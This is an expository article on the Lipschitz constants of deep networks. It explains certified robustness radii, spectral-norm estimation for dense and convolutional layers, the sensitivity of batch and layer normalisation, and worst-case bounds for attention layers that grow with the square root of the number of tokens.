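# Lipschitz constants of deep networks with attention layers: how architecture sets robustness bounds, and why the bounds are usually loose

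## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it certify robustness?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by a distance of 1 moves the output by at most 3. In machine learning, researchers use the constant mainly to prove that a network is robust. A limit on how fast the network's output can vary guarantees that no input change below a certain size, even one chosen by an attacker, can alter its prediction. Computing the exact constant of a large network is intractable, so researchers use upper bounds derived from the network's weights and architecture. These bounds are often so far above the true constant that the guarantee covers only changes too small to matter.

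### The definition and the choice of norm

Write f for the network and x and y for two inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair x and y. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring the length of a vector. Some functions have no such L. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give √|x| and exp(x) as examples: the first becomes arbitrarily steep near zero, the second as x grows. The functions tanh(x) and αx, whose slopes stay limited, do have one.

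The value of L depends on the norm. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2 norm, is straight-line length, while the maximum norm, or ℓ∞ norm, is the size of the largest single entry. For example, a function might add up the 3,072 numbers in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Raising every number by 0.01 raises the sum by 30.72. This input change has size 0.01 in the maximum norm, which gives a constant of 3,072, but size 0.55 in the Euclidean norm, which gives a constant of about 55. Comparing two published constants therefore means little unless they use the same norm. Most Lipschitz certificates use the Euclidean norm, and a constant stated without a norm is normally Euclidean.

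For a linear map, which multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. This is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. In the maximum norm, the constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of W.

Most of a neural network consists of linear maps. A dense layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a fixed vector, and passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the same vector to two points does not change the distance between them, and ReLU never increases it, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of the weight matrix. A convolutional layer, which applies one small array of weights at every position of an image, is also a linear map, but its matrix is very large and has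 many repeated entries.

Attention layers, the characteristic part of the transformer architecture behind today's language models, work differently. The input is a list of n vectors called tokens, each standing for a word piece or an image patch. Three linear maps turn the tokens into matrices of queries Q, keys K and values V, and the layer outputs

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of each query vector. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens. Softmax converts each row of scores into attention weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, and each output vector is the average of the values under those weights. Since the weights depend on the input, the layer is not linear, and Kim and colleagues proved that over unlimited inputs it has no finite Lipschitz constant at all.

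### From pairs of inputs to derivatives

Nobody can check every pair of inputs, so in practice people use an equivalent definition based on derivatives. The Jacobian of a network at an input is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of its Jacobian anywhere in the domain.

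This is because the straight line from x to y can be split into tiny steps. Each step changes the output by the Jacobian times that step, so the size of the change is at most the largest Jacobian norm times the step's length. Adding up the steps gives the Lipschitz inequality with that norm as L. No smaller L works, because at a point where the Jacobian norm is close to its largest value, a tiny step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most changes the output by nearly that value times the step's length.

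ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no derivative there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the equality still holds if one uses the generalized Jacobian. At a kink, this is the set of all limits of Jacobians from nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, it is every number from 0 to 1. The result holds for any input and output norms on convex regions, such as balls, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. A weighted average of Jacobians cannot have a larger norm than every Jacobian in the average, and *LipBaB* (2021) uses this fact to show that a search for the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network can skip the kinks.

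Software can compute the wrong slope at the kinks. The expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but Jordan and Dimakis point out that PyTorch, a standard programming library, computes a slope of 2 at zero because it sets the derivative of ReLU there to 0. They also show that such mismatches occur only for a set of weight values that a random choice of weights has zero probability of landing in.

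### Four quantities in a fixed order

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs that don't resemble real images or text, while a local one has to hold only within a region around one input, typically a small ball. As the ball shrinks towards a point where the network is smooth, the local constant approaches the norm of the Jacobian at that point. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that a global constant can be loose because it must cover distant pairs.

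One can also simply measure. Try many pairs of inputs, or run an attack, and record the largest magnification found. Together with the bound that a proof supplies, this gives four quantities that always stand in the same order:

measured sensitivity ≤ local constant ≤ global constant ≤ computed Lipschitz bound.

The measured value cannot exceed the local constant, because the local constant covers every pair of inputs in the region, including the pairs tried. This comparison fails if the search leaves the region. Enlarging the region can only add pairs, so the global constant is at least as large as the local one. The last inequality holds because a proven upper bound is guaranteed to be at least as large as the global constant. Some methods prove a bound for one region only, and that bound may well be smaller than the global constant.

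A low upper bound on the Lipschitz constant shows that the network is robust, and a high measurement shows that some small input changes alter its output sharply. A low measurement or a high bound is inconclusive, because the search may have missed the worst pair of inputs and the bound may be loose.

### Adversarial examples

Interest in worst cases goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They used numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that would make an image classifier output a chosen wrong label. They found a barely visible change that did this for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

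Random noise did far less damage. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Average behaviour under noise is therefore a poor guide to behaviour under attack, and the Lipschitz constant is more relevant to control because it measures the worst case. Szegedy and colleagues computed Lipschitz bounds for each layer of a network and stressed that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not imply that they exist.

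Testing a network against known attacks cannot prove that an input has no adversarial examples nearby, because a different attack may find one that they missed. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which stronger attacks repeatedly break defences that had looked sound. A certificate gives a distance from the input within which no adversarial example exists.

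### The certified radius

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used local Lipschitz constants to give what they describe as the first formal guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived a version that needs only a single Lipschitz bound for the whole network and is the easier starting point.

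A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin M is that score minus the runner-up's. Networks usually end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their ranking, so the certificate uses the scores before the softmax. Suppose class A has the highest score and an attacker adds a change δ to the input. For some class B to overtake A, A's score must fall by a and B's must rise by b, with a + b at least M.

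The Lipschitz bound limits how far the whole vector of scores can move, which means that √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖. Under this limit the attacker does best by splitting the movement equally between the two scores. Each then moves by L‖δ‖/√2, and the gap closes by √2 · L‖δ‖. As long as that is less than M, no class can overtake. The prediction is therefore safe against every change smaller than

certified radius = M / (√2 · L).

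The factor of √2 appears because the prediction depends on the difference between two scores, which can change up to √2 times as fast as the score vector. A two-class network with a single signed score doesn't need this factor. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper bound, which multiplies a Lipschitz bound for the layers before the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' last-layer weight vectors.

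The guarantee still holds if L is replaced by any upper bound on it, but the certified radius shrinks in proportion, so a bound of 10L certifies a radius one tenth as large.

Some numbers help here. A common test radius for Lipschitz methods, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson note in *LipNeXt* (2026), is 36/255, or about 0.141. Digital images store each colour value in steps of 1/255, so this radius allows an attacker to move one value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values of a small colour image by about two thirds of a step each. With a margin of 2, certifying it requires

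L ≤ 2 / (√2 × 0.141) ≈ 10.

If the best available bound is 1,000,000, the same margin gives a radius of about 0.0000014. The smallest change an ordinary image file can record, one step in one colour value, is nearly 2,800 times larger, so the certificate doesn't cover any change to such an image.

A bound of a million is realistic. Szegedy and colleagues found bounds between 2.75 and 11 for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an influential early image classifier. Magnification compounds from layer to layer, so these bounds multiply to about 790,000, leaving out the network's normalisation layers.

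### Why the constant means nothing without the margin

A Lipschitz constant L can only be judged relative to the margin M, because the certified radius is M/(√2 · L). Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten, for instance by scaling up the last layer, multiplies both L and every margin by ten, so the predictions and certified radii stay the same. When L is 10, a margin of 2 certifies the standard radius of 36/255, but a margin of 0.2 certifies only a tenth of that. A network with an L of 1 needs a margin of about 0.2 to certify the standard radius.

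Rescaling the scores changes the network's confidence but not its certified radius. With two classes and a margin of 2, softmax gives the leading class a probability of 88%. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the margin to 20 and the probability to nearly 100%, but the network is no more robust, because the certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant L, and both grow tenfold. Tsuzuku and colleagues built their training method on this ratio. During training they add √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they want, so that the correct class needs a margin large enough to certify that radius.

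### Local certificates

Hein and Andriushchenko bound the difference between two class scores directly, so their formula contains no √2. They use a local Lipschitz constant of that difference, which is valid only within a ball of radius R around the input. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by the local constant, or R if R is smaller. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for each rival.

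A larger R extends the region the proof covers, but it can also raise the limit on how fast the score difference changes. Suppose the margin is 2 and, within a distance of 0.3, the score difference changes at a rate of at most 4. The margin divided by the rate is 0.5, but the proof covers only distances up to 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3. If widening the ball to 0.6 raises the limit on the rate to 5, the quotient falls to 0.4, which is inside the ball, and the certified radius increases to 0.4. The method uses the R that gives the largest certified radius. For a linear classifier, whose slope is the same everywhere, this radius exactly equals the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

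One argument for local constants is that a good classifier's scores should ideally be nearly flat across the inputs of one class and change sharply between classes. The global constant then reflects only the steepness of those transitions, even for an input far from them.

The practical benefit of local constants is less clear. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. Tsuzuku and colleagues, working with a small convolutional network and ordinary training, estimated that the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares two proven bounds, while the second compares the largest gradients found by a search, which could easily miss a steep spot far from the data. Local constants also require more computation, since each input needs its own, whereas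 one global bound applies to every input.

### Certified accuracy

Certified radii differ from input to input, so researchers summarise them as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. LipNeXt networks are built so that their Lipschitz constant never exceeds 1. Hu and colleagues report that one LipNeXt model correctly classified 85.0% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Its certified accuracy was 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

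The network classifies 85.0% of images correctly but certifies only 73.2% at the smaller radius, 36/255. Some of the other 11.8% may have an adversarial example within that radius, while for the rest the bound may be too loose to prove that none exists. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far.

Researchers also use certified accuracy to evaluate randomized smoothing, an alternative technique that adds random noise to many copies of an input and certifies the majority vote. Its guarantee is statistical. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of certifying an input that is not robust. A Lipschitz certificate has no such error rate if the L in the formula is a proven upper bound rather than an estimate.

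## How sensitive can dense, convolutional and normalisation layers be?

A Lipschitz bound for a network normally starts from a bound for each of its layers. Software can compute the Lipschitz constants of dense and convolutional layers almost exactly. Activation functions and pooling have small constants that follow from short calculations. Layer normalisation, which most transformers contain, has a constant in the hundreds at typical settings.

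### Dense layers and power iteration

A dense layer whose weight matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in the maximum norm. This is the largest absolute row sum of W, which can be computed exactly in a single pass over the weights. In the Euclidean norm, the constant is the spectral norm of W, about 1.618. Finding the spectral norm of a large matrix requires an iterative method.

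The usual method is power iteration. It starts from a random vector u of length 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply u by W. The length of the result is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
2. Multiply that result by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, which has W's rows as its columns.
3. Divide by the length, so that the new u again has length 1, and return to step 1.

Any starting vector is a mixture of W's singular directions, and each round multiplies the part along each direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The part with the largest singular value therefore grows fastest and eventually dominates. Starting from u = (1, 0), the first three estimates for the example matrix are 1, 1.581 and 1.617.

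These estimates approach the spectral norm from below, because each is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, and that factor cannot exceed the norm. A run that stops early therefore underestimates the norm, which makes the certified radius too large. The certificate may then cover input changes that alter the prediction.

The method is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, tested it on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000. The estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 rounds and 0.14% too low after 100. Some runs needed up to 5,000 rounds to converge. If the norm estimates for 20 layers were each 3.3% too low, their product would be about half the true value.

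Precision matters less during training. The weights change only slightly between training steps, so Tsuzuku and colleagues keep the vector u from the previous step and run one round per step. For certification, they add a safety allowance calculated from the size of the layer's input and how much the estimate moved in the last round. Their theorem guarantees that one random start gives a valid upper bound with a probability of only about 20%. Taking the largest result from 128 random starts reduces the probability of failure to below one in a trillion.

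### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues proposed a method that approaches the spectral norm from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. It begins with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest one. On its own, the Frobenius norm is a poor bound. For a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values, it is about 32 times too high.

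Gram iteration improves it by replacing W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and then repeating the replacement. After a few rounds the largest singular value dwarfs the others and accounts for nearly all of the Frobenius norm. Taking a square root for each squaring brings the result back to the original scale. After t squarings, the bound is

(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(t+1),

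where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of W. For the example matrix this gives 1.732 before any squaring, then 1.627 and 1.6181, against a true value of 1.6180.

On the random matrices, ten rounds of Gram iteration took 1.8 milliseconds and gave an estimate 0.0007% too high. A hundred rounds of power iteration took 10 milliseconds and gave an estimate 0.14% too low. The drawback, which matters a lot for convolutions, is that Gram iteration has to store and multiply the whole matrix, whereas power iteration only needs the product of the matrix and a vector.

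### The matrix behind a convolution

The small array of weights in a convolutional layer is called its kernel. For a row of five pixels and a kernel (a, b, c), the layer's matrix is

```
b c 0 0 a
a b c 0 0
0 a b c 0
0 0 a b c
c 0 0 a b
```

Each row is the one above it, shifted one place to the right. The a in the top right corner and the c in the bottom left come from circular padding, which treats the image as if its right edge were joined to its left. Most practical networks instead use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros and makes those two corner entries zero. For two-dimensional images, the matrix consists of blocks of this form, arranged in the same shifted pattern, and each pair of input and output channels has its own set of blocks.

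A convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 kernel, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. But on a grid of 56 by 56 positions, the matrix that represents the layer has 200,704 rows and as many columns, or about 40 billion entries.

Power iteration can avoid building this matrix. To multiply u by W, we run the layer without its bias. To multiply by Wᵀ, we run the transposed convolution, which sends each output value back through the same weights to the inputs that contributed to it. Tsuzuku and colleagues use automatic differentiation for this step. The gradient of ½‖Wu‖² with respect to u is WᵀWu, so the same code works for any linear layer. The method handles both kinds of padding, but it still underestimates the norm, and each iteration takes longer for larger images or kernels.

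### Exact norms by Fourier transform

Circular padding makes it possible to compute a convolutional layer's singular values exactly. The convolution then treats all positions alike, so it turns a wave pattern into a wave of the same frequency, rescaled and shifted. With a single channel, the rescaling factors are the layer's singular values, and the Fourier transform of the kernel gives them directly. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix that describes how waves in the input channels combine into waves in the output channels.

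Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) proved in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* that the singular values of the layer are those of all these small matrices combined, so the spectral norm is the largest of them. For the layer with 64 channels, this means working with 3,136 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one matrix with 200,704 rows. For an n by n grid, the number of operations falls by a factor of roughly n⁴, or about ten million when n is 56. The code is two lines long in the numerical library NumPy.

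Delattre and colleagues made this faster by running Gram iteration on all the small matrices in parallel. They tested it on ResNet18, an image classifier, with weights trained on ImageNet photographs. The norms of its 20 convolutional layers ranged from 1.21 to 17.6. Gram iteration matched the exact circular values to within 0.01 and took 0.04 seconds for the whole network, while the exact method took 185 seconds.

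However, ResNet18 uses zero padding, and a norm calculated for circular padding is not necessarily an upper bound for zero padding. For one layer, Delattre and colleagues report a circular-padding value of 4.39 and a zero-padding value of 4.41 from power iteration. Power iteration can only underestimate the norm, so the layer's true norm is higher than the supposed bound. This contradicts their statement that their values are always above the zero-padding reference.

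Padding the n by n image with zeros to fill a grid of n + k − 1 by n + k − 1, where k is the width of the kernel, solves this. Applying the circular convolution on that grid and discarding the extra outputs gives exactly the zero-padded layer. Adding zeros leaves the Euclidean norm of the input unchanged, and discarding outputs cannot increase the norm of the output, so the norm of the circular convolution on the larger grid is a valid upper bound for the layer. The same reasoning covers layers with a stride, which compute outputs only at every second or third position.

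*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration directly to zero padding. It repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself instead of squaring the matrix, so a 3 by 3 kernel grows to 5 by 5, then 9 by 9, then 17 by 17. Sums of the absolute values in the final kernel, after taking the matching root, give an upper bound on the norm, and the calculation does not depend on the image size.

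Precise bounds on each layer are worth the effort because the layers' bounds multiply. In the ResNet18 comparison, a closed-form bound that takes little compute was between 1.4 and 7.7 times the reference value on individual layers, but about 30 billion times the reference value for the whole network.

### Why the flattened kernel is not enough

Some earlier methods reshaped the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and used that matrix's spectral norm in place of the layer's.

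The norm of a flattened convolution kernel can underestimate the norm of the layer. For example, a 3 by 3 averaging kernel with one input channel and one output channel has nine weights of 1/9. Flattened into a row, it has a norm of √(9 × 1/81) = 1/3, but the layer's true norm under circular padding is 1. An image with the same value everywhere passes through unchanged, so the norm is at least 1. It cannot be higher, because the layer rescales each frequency by at most the sum of the absolute weights, which is also 1.

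Suppose we normalise this layer by dividing the kernel by its flattened norm, 1/3. Each of the nine weights becomes 1/3 and the flattened kernel has norm 1, but the layer triples every constant image. A certified radius computed with a layer constant of 1 would therefore be three times too large.

The error arises because the layer uses each pixel in up to nine overlapping patches. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that the true norm lies between the flattened norm and √n times the flattened norm, where n is the largest number of patches that share a pixel. For a 3 by 3 kernel moving one pixel at a time, √n is 3, so the averaging kernel reaches the upper limit. Multiplying the flattened norm by √n therefore gives a valid but often loose bound.

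The shortcut can still be useful for improving accuracy. When Sedghi and colleagues limited the singular values of the flattened kernels during training, their best accuracy was the same as with the exact method. This result comes from one network on one dataset, and accuracy on ordinary images does not show whether the limit holds for the layer itself.

### Activation functions and pooling

An activation function acts on each number separately, so its Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. For ReLU this is 1. GELU, a smooth alternative common in transformers, multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density. The slope is largest at x = √2, where it equals 0.921 + 0.208, or about 1.13. The small excess over 1 compounds with depth, so twelve GELU layers contribute a factor of about 4.3 to a product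 bound.

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small windows of it. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window and has a Euclidean constant of 1 if the windows don't overlap. Average pooling over separate k by k windows has a constant of 1/k. Where windows overlap, the √n rule applies again. With 3 by 3 windows that move two pixels at a time, up to four windows share a pixel, which doubles the bound. Max pooling reaches this bound of 2. If the shared pixel is the largest in all four windows, raising it by 1 raises four outputs by 1, a change of length 2.

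| Layer | Euclidean Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| GELU | about 1.13 |
| Max pooling, separate windows | 1 |
| Max pooling, 3 by 3 windows, stride 2 | 2 |
| Average pooling, separate k by k windows | 1/k |
| Average pooling, 3 by 3 windows, stride 2 | at most 2/3 |

In the maximum norm, both kinds of pooling have a constant of 1 whether or not the windows overlap.

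### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a layer's output. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. At inference, when the trained network makes predictions, it uses fixed averages collected during training, so that channel i becomes

γᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/√(vᵢ + ε) + βᵢ.

Here μᵢ and vᵢ are the stored mean and variance, γᵢ and βᵢ are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With everything except xᵢ fixed, the layer is linear apart from a constant shift. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest |γᵢ|/√(vᵢ + ε) over all channels. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) gives the same formula, without ε, for the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and the norm that adds up absolute values.

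Batch normalisation can have a large Lipschitz constant. For example, a channel with γ = 1 and a stored variance of 0.01 has a factor of 10. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that earlier work left batch normalisation out of its calculations, so the resulting figures do not bound the full network. Limiting only the convolutions doesn't bound it either. Sedghi and colleagues capped the convolution norms of a 32-layer network at 0.5, down from between 2.5 and 2.8, and its error on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.2% to 5.3%. But the network also contained batch normalisation, whose learned scales can magnify the signal again.

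Multiplying the constants of a linear layer and the batch normalisation after it can also give a bound that is much too large. Suppose the linear layer multiplies one channel by 10 and another by 0.1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave both channels unchanged and have a constant of 1. Batch normalisation tends to produce this pattern because it divides each channel by its standard deviation. Tsuzuku and colleagues avoid the problem by treating a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear map and computing a single norm.

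### Layer normalisation

Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance from the current token's d entries, even at inference. Because the scaling depends on the input, the layer is not linear.

Write a token as c + δ, where c is a vector with the same value in every entry and the entries of δ average zero. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, layer normalisation removes c and returns

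δ / √(s² + ε),

where s is the standard deviation of the entries. Subtracting the mean is harmless, with a constant of 1. The trouble comes from the division. When the token is nearly constant, s² is negligible beside ε and the output is approximately δ/√ε, so the layer magnifies small differences by 1/√ε. For the common setting ε = 0.00001, that is about 316.

This is also the global maximum, because the steepest slope at a token with standard deviation s is 1/√(s² + ε). That slope is about 1 when s is 1, about 10 when s is 0.1, and 316 only when s is zero. A network whose tokens all have standard deviations well above zero never comes near the maximum, but a global bound must also cover inputs where s is zero. In a transformer with 12 blocks and two layer normalisations in each, the normalisations would multiply the product bound by 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰. With a learned scale γ, each layer's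 factor is at most the largest |γᵢ| divided by √ε.

With ε = 0, the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. The tokens c + δ and c − δ produce opposite outputs, each of length √d however small δ is. The outputs therefore stay 2√d apart even when the tokens are arbitrarily close together.

RMSNorm, a simpler variant used in many recent language models, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. It has the same problem near the zero vector. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) write both formulas without ε, which is enough to bound the size of the tokens that enter attention. A Lipschitz bound for the normalisation and attention together must also include the slope of the division.

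A larger ε lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant, to 10 at ε = 0.01, but it also weakens the normalisation of tokens whose spread is small. Removing the division would lower the constant to 1, but the division keeps the attention layer's inputs within a fixed range, and without such a range attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

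## How sensitive can an attention layer be?

When layer normalisation keeps the tokens within a fixed distance of the origin, the Lipschitz constant of an attention layer is finite, but in the worst case it grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Near a particular input, the layer may be far less sensitive, depending on how it spreads its attention weights.

The tokens are x₁, …, xₙ, and the score of token j for token i is xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where the matrix A combines the query weights, the key weights and the division by √d. The attention weights of token i are pᵢ₁, …, pᵢₙ. Output i is Wmᵢ, where W is the value weight matrix and mᵢ = pᵢ₁x₁ + … + pᵢₙxₙ is the weighted average of the tokens. Distances are Euclidean, taken over all entries of all tokens together.

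### Why attention has no global constant

Kim and colleagues found an entry of the Jacobian that can grow without limit. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number, W is 1 and A is a number a. The derivative of output i with respect to token i is then

a·Varᵢ + a·pᵢᵢ·xᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) + pᵢᵢ.

Here Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens under token i's attention weights, the weighted average of the squared distances (xⱼ − mᵢ)². The final pᵢᵢ appears because token i is included in its own average. The rest appears because moving token i changes its scores, and therefore its attention weights.

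When xᵢ is zero, every score of token i is zero, so its attention weights are all 1/n, whatever the other tokens are. The middle term is also zero, and the derivative is a times the ordinary variance of the tokens, plus 1/n. Moving the other tokens further apart raises the variance without limit, so no finite L bounds the derivative everywhere.

The derivative grows with the square of the spread because distance has two effects. When token i moves, the scores of distant tokens change faster than those of nearby ones, and shifting weight between distant tokens also moves the average further.

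For example, take the three tokens 0, t and −t with a = 1. The variance is 2t²/3, so the derivative at the zero token is 2t²/3 + 1/3, which is 1 when t = 1 and 67 when t = 10. With t = 10, moving the zero token to 0.1 changes its output from 0 to about 5.8. The derivative is this large only near zero, however. When the token reaches 0.5, the token at 10 gets nearly all the weight, so the output is 9.9 and the derivative has dropped to about 0.75.

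The full proof covers tokens with any number of entries, layers with several attention heads, and every ℓp norm, the family that includes the Euclidean and maximum norms. In higher dimensions, the covariance matrix of the tokens replaces the variance. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not remove the effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that it could make training unstable when some tokens are near zero and others are large.

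### How normalisation limits the tokens

The layer has a finite Lipschitz constant once we restrict the tokens to a bounded region, as is true of any function with continuous derivatives. The constant depends on the size of the region, so we need a bound R on the length of every token.

Layer normalisation limits the length of each token's vector. Before the learned scale and shift, that length is at most the square root of the number of entries in the vector. For BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two early language models with 768 entries per token, this limit is 27.7. The learned scale multiplies the limit by at most its largest absolute entry, and the learned shift adds at most its own length. The resulting limit, R, therefore depends on the network's weights but not on its input.

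Castin and colleagues point out that this works for both common arrangements of a transformer block. Most current models normalise the tokens just before attention. The original transformer normalised them after each residual connection, so they were already normalised when they reached the next attention layer.

R matters mainly through the product ‖A‖R², which is the largest score that any pair of tokens could have. With R = 27.7, R² is 768, so ‖A‖R² reaches 100 when the spectral norm of A is 0.13. Halving the length of every token and multiplying A by four would leave every score unchanged.

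### A bound that grows with √n

To see where the bound comes from, suppose each token xⱼ moves by a tiny amount δⱼ. Output i then changes by

W [ Σⱼ pᵢⱼδⱼ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)(xᵢᵀAδⱼ) + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)(δᵢᵀAxⱼ) ].

The first sum is the change in the values that the layer averages. The second comes from the keys, since moving token j changes token i's score for token j. The third comes from token i's query and contains the covariance from Kim and colleagues' proof.

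If all the movements together have length 1, each sum has its own limit:

- **Values:** at most √n. If every token puts all its weight on the same token, moving that token by 1 moves all n averages by 1, which is a change of length √n.
- **Keys:** at most ‖A‖R²√n. A token's key affects the scores that all n tokens give it, so the factor √n appears again.
- **Queries:** at most ‖A‖R². A token's query affects only its own output.

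The limits for keys and queries also use the fact that the variance of points within a distance R of the origin cannot exceed R². Castin and colleagues combine the three limits into the theorem

L ≤ √3 · ‖W‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n).

This bound grows in proportion to √n when ‖A‖R² is fixed. It is larger than necessary because the √3 comes from a general inequality for squaring a sum of three terms. Adding the three limits directly gives ‖W‖(√n + ‖A‖R²(√n + 1)), which is never larger than the bound with √3. The 4n + 1 is also larger than necessary, since the published proof gives n + 1.

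Castin and colleagues also give a version that uses the largest distance between two tokens rather than R alone. This helps when the tokens lie close together but far from the origin, because changing the attention weights has little effect on an average of similar tokens.

### A bound that does not depend on n

The √n bound becomes useless for extremely long inputs. Castin and colleagues therefore state another bound, based on earlier calculations that treat the tokens as a distribution of points rather than a list:

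L ≤ ‖W‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²)e^(2‖A‖R²).

The bound does not depend on the number of tokens, n. Every score lies between −‖A‖R² and ‖A‖R², so two scores of the same token differ by at most 2‖A‖R². Softmax takes the exponential of the scores, so one attention weight can be at most e^(2‖A‖R²) times another. When n is much larger than this ratio, no token can receive more than a small share of the weight, and moving a single token no longer has a large effect on every output.

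The exponential grows so fast that this bound is useful only when the scores are small. The table compares the two for ‖W‖ = 1 and 196 tokens, the number a vision transformer gets by cutting a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 pixel patches.

| ‖A‖R² | Bound that grows with √n | Bound that does not depend on n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 382 |
| 10 | 486 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 4,900 | 2 × 10⁸⁹ |

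When ‖A‖R² is 1, the length-independent bound is smaller than the √n bound for inputs of 59 tokens or more. When ‖A‖R² is 100, it is smaller only for inputs of at least about 10¹⁷³ tokens. Castin and colleagues found values of roughly 100 to 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2 for a closely related quantity that is never larger than ‖A‖R², so the √n bound is the relevant one for real transformers.

Adding the three limits directly lowers the √n figures to 29 when ‖A‖R² is 1 and about 1,500 when it is 100. Both are still well above the bound of about 10 that a whole network needs to certify the standard radius at a margin of 2. The other layers would have to shrink the signal considerably to offset a single attention layer.

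### Why √n is unavoidable in the worst case

A better proof cannot remove the √n, because the layer is that sensitive at some inputs. Suppose A has a negative eigenvalue −γ with unit eigenvector u. Castin and colleagues construct inputs this sensitive by placing one token at Ru and the other n − 1 tokens at −Ru. Each token at −Ru then gives the token at Ru a score of γR² and every token at −Ru, including itself, a score of −γR².

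The crowd therefore attends mostly to the lone token. If that token moves, n − 1 outputs move with it, all in the same direction. For W equal to the identity matrix, this shows that

L ≥ √(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2γR²)).

A similar arrangement works for a positive eigenvalue, with the crowd at Ru/2 instead of −Ru. The attraction is weaker there, so γ in the formula is one eighth of the eigenvalue.

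The denominator depends on how strongly attention favors the lone token and on how many other tokens share the weight. A token in the crowd gives the lone token e^(2γR²) times the weight it gives each of the n − 1 crowd tokens. As long as n − 1 is no larger than that factor, the lone token gets at least half the weight and L is at least √(n − 1)/2. This condition holds only up to eight tokens when γR² = 1, but up to about 10⁸⁷ tokens when γR² = 100, far more than any real input contains. For 196 tokens at γR² = 100, the lone token gets almost all the weight, so the lower bound is about √195, or 14.

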